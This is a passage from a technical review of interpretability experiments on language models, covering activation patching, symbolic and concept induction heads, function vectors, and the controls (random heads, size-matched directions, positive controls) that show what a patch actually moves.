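In another experiment, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model sequences of 29 numbers in which no number repeats, but the differences between neighbours do. One sequence begins 403, 405, 400, later contains 411, 417, 409, and reaches 444 and then 450 near the end. The difference between 444 and 450 is 6, the same as between 411 and 417. That earlier 6 was followed by −8, so the number after 450 should be 442.

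The model's average error was 4.27, and its predictions explained 99.6 percent of the variance. These figures are weak evidence for the strong performance that Chowdhury and colleagues report. The differences the model has to add lie between −9 and 9, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5 and also explain nearly all of the variance. For the patching experiments, however, they used 100 sequences that the model had continued exactly.

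The proposed rule is that the model finds the earlier difference that followed a match and adds it to the last number. The test used a receiving prompt of 29 numbers, all 100. The residual stream from the original sequence was patched into this prompt one position at a time, from a given layer onwards. If the patch at 409 carries the difference −8, the model should answer 92. If it carries the number itself, the model should favour 409, and if it carries the finished answer, the model should favour 442. If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer 100.

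When Chowdhury and colleagues patched the position of 409, the probability of 100 plus the difference rose sharply, starting at about layer 14. This is good evidence that the model adds a stored difference to whatever number comes last. They report the average rise in probability, but not how often the predicted number became the model's top answer.

The test provides weaker evidence about how the model finds the difference. A flat sequence contains nothing to trigger that search, so the researchers also inserted the final token's queries from the original run. These queries may already have encoded which position to attend to. Every sequence also had the same layout, with the right difference always 16 numbers before the answer. A model that counted back 16 places would therefore produce the same results as one that matched the last difference.

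Chowdhury and colleagues tried to separate the two by swapping the keys at 417 and 409 but not the values. If the keys fully determined the choice, the model should have added 6 instead of −8 and answered 456. The swap made 456 more likely, but still less likely than 442. They conclude that the model relies more on the differences than on their positions.

This conclusion seems too strong. In an induction circuit, the key at 409 would also carry the preceding difference, 6, so swapping keys moves both the position and the difference. A clearer test would change the last difference in the sequence from 6 to 2. The earlier 2 was followed by −5, so a model that matches differences should add −5, while one that counts back 16 places should still add −8.

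## Testing for an abstract state that does not depend on the words

The rule for number sequences still refers to particular values in the prompt, such as an earlier difference of 6. A description based on an abstract state, such as "this sentence is a complaint", should hold however the sentence is worded.

### Two predictions to test together

If this kind of description is correct, patching from a source prompt should have the same effect after researchers change every word of the prompt but keep the property. If they instead change the property and as little else as possible, the effect should change to match.

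Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence that a head tracks an abstract state. For the invented head that helps to close an aside, replacing the words after the opening bracket in the source should leave the closing marks just as likely, but a head that does nothing would also pass this test. Removing the bracket should make the closing marks less likely, but a head that responds only to brackets would pass that test too.

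The hardest test combines the two by patching from a source prompt that shares no words with the receiving prompt and has a different property. If the model then gives the answer that fits the source prompt's property, using a word that appears only in the receiving prompt, the patch can't have worked by copying a word.

### Which word to repeat

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple property, whether groups of three tokens follow an ABA or an ABB pattern. In ABA, the last token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt contains two complete groups and a third that lacks its last token. The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on associations between words. Llama-3-70B completes 95 percent of these prompts correctly.

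The researchers propose that three types of attention head do this in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last token of each complete group. They find the earlier copy of that token and record its place in the group, ideally without recording the token itself.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They use these records to predict which place the missing token will repeat.
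- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token at that place in the unfinished group and copy it.

To separate heads that carry the rule from heads that carry a token, Yang and colleagues used two contrasts. Here they are with ordinary words instead of random tokens:

| Prompt | First group | Second group | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | lamp river lamp | coat seven coat | moon fish | moon |
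| Source with the other rule | river lamp lamp | seven coat coat | fish moon | moon |
| Source with the other answer | lamp river lamp | coat seven coat | fish moon | fish |

The first source follows ABB, but its correct answer is also "moon". If a head carries the rule, patching it from this source should make the model repeat the second word of the receiving prompt's unfinished group and answer "fish". If the head carries the answer word, the model should still answer "moon". The second source has the same rule as the receiving prompt but a different answer word. Patching a head that carries the rule from this source should leave the answer at "moon", while patching a head that carries the answer word should change it to the source's answer. A head with no effect leaves the answer at "moon" with either source.

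Yang and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the logit difference towards the predicted word, averaged over 20 prompts. Changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the last token of each complete group, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Changing the answer word had an effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. The effects appeared in the order they had proposed. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type soon brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left. That is an easy comparison, though, because the researchers picked those heads for their low scores.

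The heads that carry the rule are not perfectly abstract. Their outputs on different prompts were similar mainly when the rule was the same, but also somewhat similar when the token was the same. Yang and colleagues describe the property these heads carry as a symbolic variable, but a simpler property, "first place" or "second place" in a group of three, would predict the same results.

### The same rule in different words

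Within each contrast, the prompts contain the same words, so they don't show whether the rule signal would remain if all the words changed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this on three smaller models. The receiving prompts had only one complete group, which is often too little for these models, and the source prompts had ten. Wessel patched the symbolic induction heads from two kinds of source prompt. Matched sources included the receiving prompt's words and had the same right answer, while unmatched sources followed the same rule but shared no words with the receiving prompt.

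The table gives the percentage of ABA prompts that each model completed correctly.

| Model | No patch | Matched source | Unmatched source | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In the Llama model, unmatched sources worked as well as matched ones. The patch accounts for only part of the 83 percent, because the model already got 59.5 percent right without one. In Gemma, unmatched sources produced only 69 percent of the improvement from matched ones, and in Qwen only 52 percent. Wessel concludes that the heads in these two models carry a signal about particular tokens as well as an abstract one. Since the matched sources had the same right answer as the receiving prompt, the extra signal might be the answer itself.

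To test the second prediction, Wessel removed the examples from the receiving prompt. A prompt consisting only of "moon fish" doesn't indicate which word to repeat, and Gemma repeated the first word 1 percent of the time and the second 7.5 percent. Wessel then patched both the symbolic induction heads and the retrieval heads from sources that ended in the same two words. The model repeated the first word 56 percent of the time with an ABA source and the second word 72.5 percent of the time with an ABB source.

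Some of this may be copying, because retrieval heads carry the answer word, which the sources contained. The stricter results come from patching only the symbolic induction heads, using sources that shared no words with the receiving prompt. Llama then repeated the first word in 38.5 percent of cases with an ABA source and the second in 38 percent with an ABB source, up from 2.5 and 1 percent without a patch. Gemma reached 23 and 36.5 percent. Qwen reached 26.5 percent for ABB but only 1 percent for ABA. The signal therefore passes the combined test in Llama and Gemma, though it determines the answer in fewer than half the prompts.

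Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. In Yang and colleagues' model, symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, but at 0.82 with scores for function-vector heads, which earlier research had identified in tasks such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers make a function vector by averaging each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for one task and summing the averages. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task. The averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one prompt's words.

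Wessel made a function vector for each rule and added it to Gemma's residual stream on prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 percent for ABA and from 11 to 88.5 percent for ABB, while random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to almost zero. When Wessel switched off the retrieval heads, the ABA vector raised accuracy to only 13 percent, which fits the proposal that those heads turn the rule into a word. But Wessel had to multiply the vectors by 25. At its original strength, the ABA vector raised accuracy to only 2 percent. The experiment shows that later heads can use such a signal, but it is weaker evidence of how much they rely on it in an ordinary run.

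Wessel also looked for the three types of head in another task, where the prompt shows "a b c" becoming "a b d" and the model has to change other letters in the same way. Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head and strongest retrieval head were the same as before, but the symbol abstraction heads were different. The later stages may therefore be more general than the first.

### The class of a sentence

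The circuit for labelling sentences with "foo" and "bar" is supposed to carry something richer, the class of a whole sentence. Gao and Gao tested this with twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one span. Four of their twins change the following:

- one example sentence, for a sentence of the other class
- one example sentence, for a different sentence of the same class and length
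- the labels, with "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout
- the final sentence, which the model has to label, for one of the other class

The first two twins test the two predictions. In Qwen3-4B, they changed the log-probability margin of the right label by −2.87 and +0.08, as described earlier. The fall of 2.87 divides the label's odds by about 18, while the interval for +0.08 includes zero. The effect of the class was much smaller in the other two models, at −0.33 in SmolLM3-3B and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B. The control change of 0.08 in Qwen3-4B is negligible next to 2.87, but a change of that size would not be negligible next to 0.23.

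A sentence of the same class can also share surface features with the one it replaces. Gao and Gao say that the classes in their original prompts were surface regularities. In one prompt, for example, the nonsense words in one class all end in "om" and those in the other all end in "ak". They later used natural concepts, such as animals against food, and kept only the circuit's heads active at the end of the prompt. With arbitrary symbols as labels, the margin fell by only 0.05 in Qwen. In Llama it fell by 0.58, compared with about 1.5 for a random set of heads. So the circuit also works with natural concepts, but two of the four were English against Spanish and questions against statements, which a few common words can distinguish. A stronger test would replace a sentence with one that has the same meaning but none of the same cues.

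#### Where the class and the label are stored

Each label token's residual stream holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels that followed sentences of the right class. Gao and Gao patched keys and values separately to find out how the readers use the label and the class. The figures are changes in the margin in Qwen.

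| What the twin changes | Whole twin | Keys of the eight sharpest readers | Values of the eight sharpest readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class of one sentence | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| The labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |

The class affects the answer through the keys by determining where the readers attend, and the label affects it through the values because it is what the readers copy. Eight readers account for only part of either effect. For the class, patching the label tokens' keys throughout layers 21 to 29 gave −2.35 of the −2.87 effect.

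When they patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, they reproduced the full −7.18 exactly. Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so after the patch every other position receives exactly what it would have received in the twin prompt. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, can show how the model does the task.

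The model also has to represent the class of the final sentence. Replacing that sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 1.33, and patching two heads reproduced 40 percent of this drop. These heads write the class in a direction almost unrelated to the one used at the label tokens (their cosine is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction). The model therefore uses one direction for the class at the labels and another at the end, rather than a single vector wherever the class matters, and the readers' query and key matrices match the two.

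Gao and Gao also wrote the state directly into the activations. Their models couldn't learn from examples to label words as having an odd or even number of letters, and no simple method could read this property from the activations. When Gao and Gao added a class direction at both the matching labels and the final sentence, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 percent. Adding it in only one of these places had almost no effect.

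#### A formula for the readers' attention

If the readers respond only to class, the share of attention they give to the right labels should depend on how many labels match, whatever the sentences say. Gao and Gao derive a formula for this share, m, from the softmax:

m = n_m e^L / (n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink))

N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n_m is the number of those that follow a sentence of the right class. L is a matching label's attention score, on a scale where a non-matching label scores zero. L_sink is the score of the first position in the prompt, which receives the attention these heads don't use elsewhere, and n_rest covers all other positions. Each head has its own L, L_sink and n_rest. The data can't determine L_sink and n_rest separately because they affect the result only through the sum n_rest + e^(L_sink).

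The researchers fitted these constants on prompts with twelve examples divided among two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. They then used the same constants to predict the attention on prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had decided in advance that the median error should be below 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and nearly all the predictions were too high. One Qwen head shows why. It gave 18 percent of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19 percent when there were nine. Suppose e^L is 3 and n_rest + e^(L_sink) is 76. The formula then gives 18/100, or 18 percent, for six matches out of twelve, but 27/112, or 24 percent, for nine out of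 eighteen. The real head divides a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. This is evidence against the formula, but not against the claim that the heads respond to class.

Other parts of the circuit do respond to particular tokens. The readers barely attend to the labels unless at least one label is repeated. Heads in early layers detect the repetition by attending from each label to earlier copies of the same token, and their signal lowers the readers' attention to the first position. When all four labels in a prompt were different, Qwen produced a label only 10 percent of the time, though Llama still did so 67 percent of the time. A description of the whole circuit therefore must include both an abstract state for the class and a surface token pattern for the repetition.

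Wording also matters when the labels have meanings of their own. Gao and Gao used "animal" and "food" as labels, then swapped them so that sentences about animals had the label "food". In Qwen, the margin in favor of the label consistent with the examples was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. The part of the margin that follows the examples is half the sum of these numbers, about 2.9, and the part that follows the meaning of the words is half the difference, about 2.5. Most of the part that follows meaning comes from outside the circuit.

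### The meaning of a word

A word and its translation share a meaning but often no tokens, which makes translation a good test of abstraction. Feucht and colleagues used translation to study what they call concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words.

To find these heads, the researchers used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contains a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then repeats the sequence and stops after "w". A second prompt has the same ending but unrelated tokens before it, so nothing in it suggests "ax". The researchers patched one head at a time from the first prompt into the second, at the token just before "w", and measured the probability of "ax" after "w". A head that copies one token at a time could help predict "w" but not "ax", so a rise in that probability suggests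 that the head carries the whole word. They found token induction heads similarly, using random tokens and measuring only the next one.

A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by copying several tokens at once, without treating them as a word. But when random tokens replaced the words, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", the token heads attend to "window", while the concept heads attend to the last token, "ane", by which point the model has processed the whole word.

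The researchers then removed each kind of head while the model worked through lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translating the words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy them. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because both kinds of head can do this. When asked to repeat a sentence, the model without token heads paraphrased it, writing "many times" where the original had "many cases". Another model, tested the same way, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

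The separation is weaker for single-token words, so part of it may reflect the difference between short and long words. Removing token heads also gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models.

Removing heads shows which tasks depend on them, while patching them between prompts in different languages tests what information they carry. Feucht and colleagues took a source prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and a receiving prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they patched the concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the meaning of the answer without bringing in the Italian word, even though the prompts were in different languages. Patching worked best with about 80 heads, and the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained the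 expected word or formed part of it.

Patching function-vector heads had the opposite effect. With a French-to-English source prompt and a German-to-Russian receiving prompt, the model translated the receiving prompt's word into English. So the function-vector heads carry mainly the task, while the other set carries mainly the meaning. The two sets overlap, because in both Llama models the same head ranks first in each set.

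### Heads that look abstract but matter less

In the experiments described so far, function-vector heads carried the ABA rule across different words and the target language from one pair of languages to another, but the source and receiving prompts always had the same layout. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the layout as well. They tested four models on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, and presented each relation as a list of examples in English, as a list in another language, and as a multiple-choice question.

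Opiełka and colleagues selected heads in two ways. The first was patching, which finds the heads that push the model towards the right answer and gives function vectors. The second compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and picked the heads whose outputs were most alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever their layout. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector.

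The function vectors depended heavily on the prompt's layout. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended lists and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. The two methods also picked mostly different heads, with none in common among their top five in any model and at most four among their top twenty.

The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to prompts that mix antonyms with translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favours the French translation and gives the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector.

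| Layout the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French list | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded the language as well as the relation, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the punctuation that starts an answer. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely every time. Across all relations, concept vectors were more consistent than function vectors but had smaller effects, and they did very little on prompts with no examples.

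Opiełka and colleagues conclude that abstract representations exist in these models but differ from the ones that drive performance. To check whether patching within one layout had biased their search, they also patched from one layout to another, and still found the function-vector heads and missed the concept heads. However, their patching score measures one head at a time, which can be misleading. Among Gao and Gao's readers, the largest effect of removing any single one was 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered the margin by 0.74.

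Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, removed heads in progressively larger groups. Their 17 models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers ranked heads in three ways: by their effect under patching, by how consistently they represented the pattern across alphabets and question types, and by how closely their outputs resembled scalp recordings of brain activity in people doing the same task. They compared each removal with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

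| Heads removed | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most like brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

So the concept heads affect the answer, although less than the function-vector heads do. The claim that they "differ from the ones that drive performance" is too strong for this task, at least when the heads act as a group.

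Two further results show why a head that looks abstract still has to be tested by intervention. Some heads attend mainly to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA, and across models their attention shifted between patterns much as people's gaze did. When Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of these heads from Llama 3.1 70B, about 16 percent of its heads, accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 percent. Removing 130 heads that attend to the repeated items lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time, so the loss of accuracy did not come from losing that information.

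### When the wording still matters

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) examines whether models use abstract states to reason about everyday situations. The researchers asked people and 46 language models about scenes with the same structure but different content. For example, a city that is north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around, and so is a painting. People were right 64 percent of the time about distant places such as cities and 58 percent about nearby objects such as paintings, and the models had similar difficulties. Some neurons in the models responded to a scene's structure and others to its content. When the researchers changed the neurons' activity, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. This evidence concerns neurons rather than attention heads, and resemblance to people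 includes making the same mistakes. Still, the study is another case where a model has an abstract representation but relies mainly on something else for the behaviour being studied.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* describes a case where a model that tracks objects through attention gives wrong answers because it keeps the wrong kind of state. Its prompts put objects in boxes, then add, remove or move some of them. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the prompt detected no up-to-date record of what each box contains. They usually classified correctly whether an object was in the box that the question was about, but located objects across all the boxes less than 30 percent of the time.

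The researchers found a signal that an object had been removed from a particular box. Probes could read it at both the object's name and the box's number, slightly better at the number. But erasing it at the number changed nothing, while erasing it at the name often brought the object back into the answer. The model seems to mark the object as removed from every box, without using the information about which box it left.

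In the original prompts, each object appeared in only one box, so "removed from this box" and "removed everywhere" gave the same answers. The researchers separated the two meanings with prompts where a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. This doesn't change the contents of Box 3, but CodeLlama left out the hat in 84 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the mark at the word "hat" restored the hat to the answer in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures. When an object was removed and then put in another box, CodeLlama still left it out 62 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so only 1 percent of the time, so it must have some way to override the mark.

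## Controls that show what a patch has moved

Most of the experiments so far replaced an activation and checked whether the model's answer or scores changed. A change alone is weak evidence for a description of what the activation carries, because the patch may have changed the answer for another reason. It may have brought in the answer word itself or general context from the source prompt, such as its topic and format, or it may have merely disturbed the model.

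Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a patch that worked almost entirely by destroying what was at the patched position. They ran the Mary-and-John task on a copy of Pythia 160M, a small open model, saved after 2,000 training steps. At that stage the model still preferred the repeated name, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt that had "Alice" there raised the difference by 0.953, enough to make the model prefer Mary on average. But random vectors of the same size raised it by 0.920, so the information about Alice made hardly any difference.

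Dahiya and Blondin used a narrower patch that did transfer information about a name. They picked out heads that favoured the repeated name and replaced only those heads' values at the first "John" with values from a prompt that had the other name there. The heads' contribution then moved away from John and towards the other name, which random disturbance would not explain.

### What each control rules out

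Suppose some heads seem to carry the instruction to add, because patching them from "8 + 2" into "8 − 2" raises the score for 10. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) follows a useful rule for choosing controls, which is that each one should isolate a single rival explanation. For this invented example, the main controls would be:

| Control | What researchers patch in | What a similar effect would suggest |
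|---|---|---|
| Same answer, another computation | the same heads from "5 × 2" | the patch carries the answer, 10 |
| Same computation as the receiving prompt, other words | the same heads from "Take 4 from 9", measuring the score for 5 | the patch carries general context from its source |
| The prompt's own activation | the same heads from "8 − 2" | the patching procedure itself changes the model |
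| Random heads | other heads from "8 + 2" | the chosen heads are nothing special |
| Random direction | noise of the same size as the real change | any disturbance of that size would do |

Other controls also exclude the answer word. Wessel used sources that shared no words with the receiving prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, instead changed what the model had to do after the patch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at the current state's token to represent a different state, without changing the token itself. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. When they changed the next move,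 the result changed to match, whereas a patch that carried a finished answer would have given the same result after either move.

General context can account for nearly all of a patch's effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option, then asked them to explain their answers. Patching activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it moved the measured score by 0.194. When the activations came from a run in which the expert recommended a different wrong option, the score moved by 0.189. The patch affected the explanation, but the specific option the expert recommended made little difference.

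Patching in the prompt's own activation should change nothing. In the Pythia study, inserting the receiving model's own activations left its accuracy at exactly 8.84 percent. This control can still miss code that changes the wrong part of an activation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that was meant to switch off one head of GPT-2 small but acted after the output matrix had mixed all the heads together. The effects measured with this code were almost uncorrelated with those from corrected code (correlation 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. The own-activation control would not have revealed the error, because copying the wrong part of an activation onto itself also changes nothing.

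Random heads used as a control should match the selected heads in output size as well as number. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that switching off 24 selected heads in Mistral-7B shifted the logit difference by 0.45. Switching off 24 random heads shifted it by only 0.01, but switching off 24 random heads with equally large output matrices shifted it by 0.31. The selected heads still had a larger effect than the size-matched heads, but the difference was much smaller than with the unmatched ones.

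One random set of heads isn't enough for a control. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies heads that let misleading cues change a model's answer. The seven selected heads recovered 89 percent of the effect. Thirty random sets of seven heads recovered 4 percent on average, but one of them recovered 29 percent. The difference is clear here, but with a weaker circuit, comparing it with only one random set could easily be misleading.

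### Why a random direction may be too easy to beat

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, compared a random direction with a more demanding control. Shan calculated the difference between a Qwen model's activations when it was asked for the number before 3 and when it was asked for the number after 3, then added this difference to the activation for a question about the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change from "next" to "previous", the model's answer should move from "j" towards "h".

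Across all the numbers and letters tested, the patch produced 55 percent of the shift that changing the instruction itself would produce. A difference taken from the wrong pair of operations produced 29 percent, so about half of the patch's effect did not depend on the right operation. Random directions of the same size produced only about 3 percent, so that control alone would have made the patch look almost entirely specific.

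Shih and colleagues found the same problem with function vectors. They compared each vector's effect with the effect of patching every later layer with activations from a prompt with correct examples. In Llama, a vector for translating into Spanish produced 82 percent of that effect, and no other direction of the same size produced more than 9 percent. In Qwen, a vector for the past tense produced 54 percent, but a vector for a different task produced at least 61 percent. A random direction produced only 18 percent, so with that as the only control, the past-tense vector would have looked specific.

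These vectors were also 77 times as large in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama, as the changes that occur naturally between the two kinds of prompt. At the size of those natural changes, they produced less than 2 percent of the reference effect. Matching a control's size to the patch does not show that the patch resembles anything the model does on its own.

Researchers who fit a direction to training data can repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels as a control. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that encoded which option the expert had recommended. Removing it had a small effect on the explanation, but a larger one than removing a random direction with similar statistics. A direction fitted to shuffled labels could not represent the recommended option, yet removing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of this effect, which the comparison with a random direction alone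 would not have shown.

### Four kinds of evidence about the same heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used several of these controls on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. The study tested four properties separately:

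- **Necessity:** switching off the heads harms one kind of task more than the others.
- **Readability:** a simple classifier can tell from the heads' outputs what the prompt asks for.
- **Repair:** after the heads have been switched off, restoring their original outputs in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** patching the heads' outputs into another prompt makes the model perform the source prompt's computation there.

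Qwen's clock arithmetic is an example of heads having the first three properties without the fourth. Switching off the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock questions and by at most 0.486 on any other task type. Restoring the output of the leading head, 0.0, at positions in the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage. Restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 0.06, so the model needs this head while it processes the question.

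Quirke then patched head 0.0 from questions that required adding hours into questions that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But in the same-computation control, where both prompts required the same operation, it rose by 1.338, making the answer about 3.8 times as likely. Scores for other answers, including impossible times, rose as well. The patch had moved general context rather than addition. This is less surprising given that head 0.0 is in the first layer and can read only the tokens' initial vectors.

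The study's main evidence table has nine rows. One is for a Qwen arithmetic head that works almost entirely at the answer positions, so the transfer test does not apply to it. These are the other eight:

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
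| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparisons | top five | 0.83 | +0.088 |

None of the eight shows a clean transfer. In the Llama and Mistral rows where the source's answer did not gain noticeably, the patch either had no effect or worked in the wrong direction. Where the source's answer did gain, controls had similar effects. For example, patching Mistral's head 8.1 moved the source's answer 0.236 closer to the right answer, but patching from a control source with the same comparison as the receiving prompt moved it 0.279 closer.

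The rows cover only five of the 15 model-task combinations. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about eight of the 15, which together included every model and every task.

Some of the tests are also less demanding than the table suggests, because "readable" can mean only that a classifier recognises the general kind of task. The classifier identified the kind of task with 91 percent accuracy from the combined outputs of Mistral's top five comparison heads. But from head 8.1 alone, it identified which of five comparisons the prompt asked for, such as largest or smallest, only 4 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so there was little reason to expect that head to carry "largest" into another prompt. Readability also did not distinguish the selected heads, since randomly chosen heads from the same layers were at least as good for telling the tasks apart.

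### What a failed transfer shows

A failed transfer might mean that the heads don't carry the computation, or that the test couldn't have detected it. To tell these apart, researchers need a positive control, which applies the same test to something they already know the model can use.

Quirke added a function vector for a comparison task to Qwen's activations on a prompt that did not fully specify the task. This raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, so the method can supply a missing instruction. But when the prompt explicitly contained the opposite instruction, the same vector had a success rate of zero. The failed transfers in the evidence table were all this harder case, in which the receiving prompt already specified another computation.

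The second positive control used a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, trained to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. Quirke trained it from three different random starting points, and it learned the task perfectly each time. In one of the three models, the residual stream at the token that specifies the operation held a compact signal for that operation. Adding the average difference between the two operations' activations at that token raised the rate at which the model gave the other operation's answer from 4 to 94 percent. The best random direction of the same size reached 33 percent. The other two models did not form a strong signal at that position, so they can't be used to check whether the test would have found one.

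This control shows that an override is possible in principle, but it was run on the residual stream of a tiny model, not on attention heads in a large one. The failed transfers show that patching these heads at these positions did not move the operation, and that the first three properties are not enough to establish that a head carries it. The models could still have a reusable signal for the operation in the MLP layers, or in a larger group of heads, since the study patched at most five. Feucht and colleagues' patches between translation prompts did override an explicit task, so attention heads can carry such a signal in some cases.

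### When random replacements come close to the real patch

Whether a control gives a reassuring or worrying result can depend on the conditions. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, studied tasks in which part of the prompt determines which operation the model should perform. They chose where to patch using one set of prompts and tested that choice on others.

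The clearest result comes from GPT-2 with three operations: addition, subtraction and copying. Patching a single position in the first layer led to the right operation 80 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent in the source runs and 33 percent by chance. Switching off the 12 most important heads lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while 60 random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1.5. The selected heads matter more than random ones, but the small drop suggests that many other heads can do the same work.

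The results for a Qwen model are harder to interpret because the success rate of random replacements varied widely between tests. In the first test, replacing only the values at the token for the operation gave the right operation every time, and replacing only the keys never did. Matched random keys and values succeeded in 18.8 percent of cases, so this test alone looks like strong evidence that the source's values carry the operation. In a rerun with patched receiving prompts, however, the random replacements succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases. In a series of tests with increasingly different wording, their success rate fell from 85.2 to 48.8 percent, while the real values still worked every time.

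The real patch did better than random replacements in every version, so something about the source's values seems to matter. But a success rate of 100 percent is much weaker evidence when random replacements reach 86 percent. Lu and colleagues accept that they have not shown the model uses information specific to the source prompt, and they treat the Qwen result as weaker support than the GPT-2 result.

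They also found that a vector trained to restore the behaviour can succeed at positions other than the one they had selected. For addition and subtraction in GPT-2, a vector trained at any of several positions eventually worked as well as the copied activation, which needed no training. A trained vector can create a new signal, so its success is weaker evidence about where the model normally keeps the information.

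### Samples, intervals and changed answers

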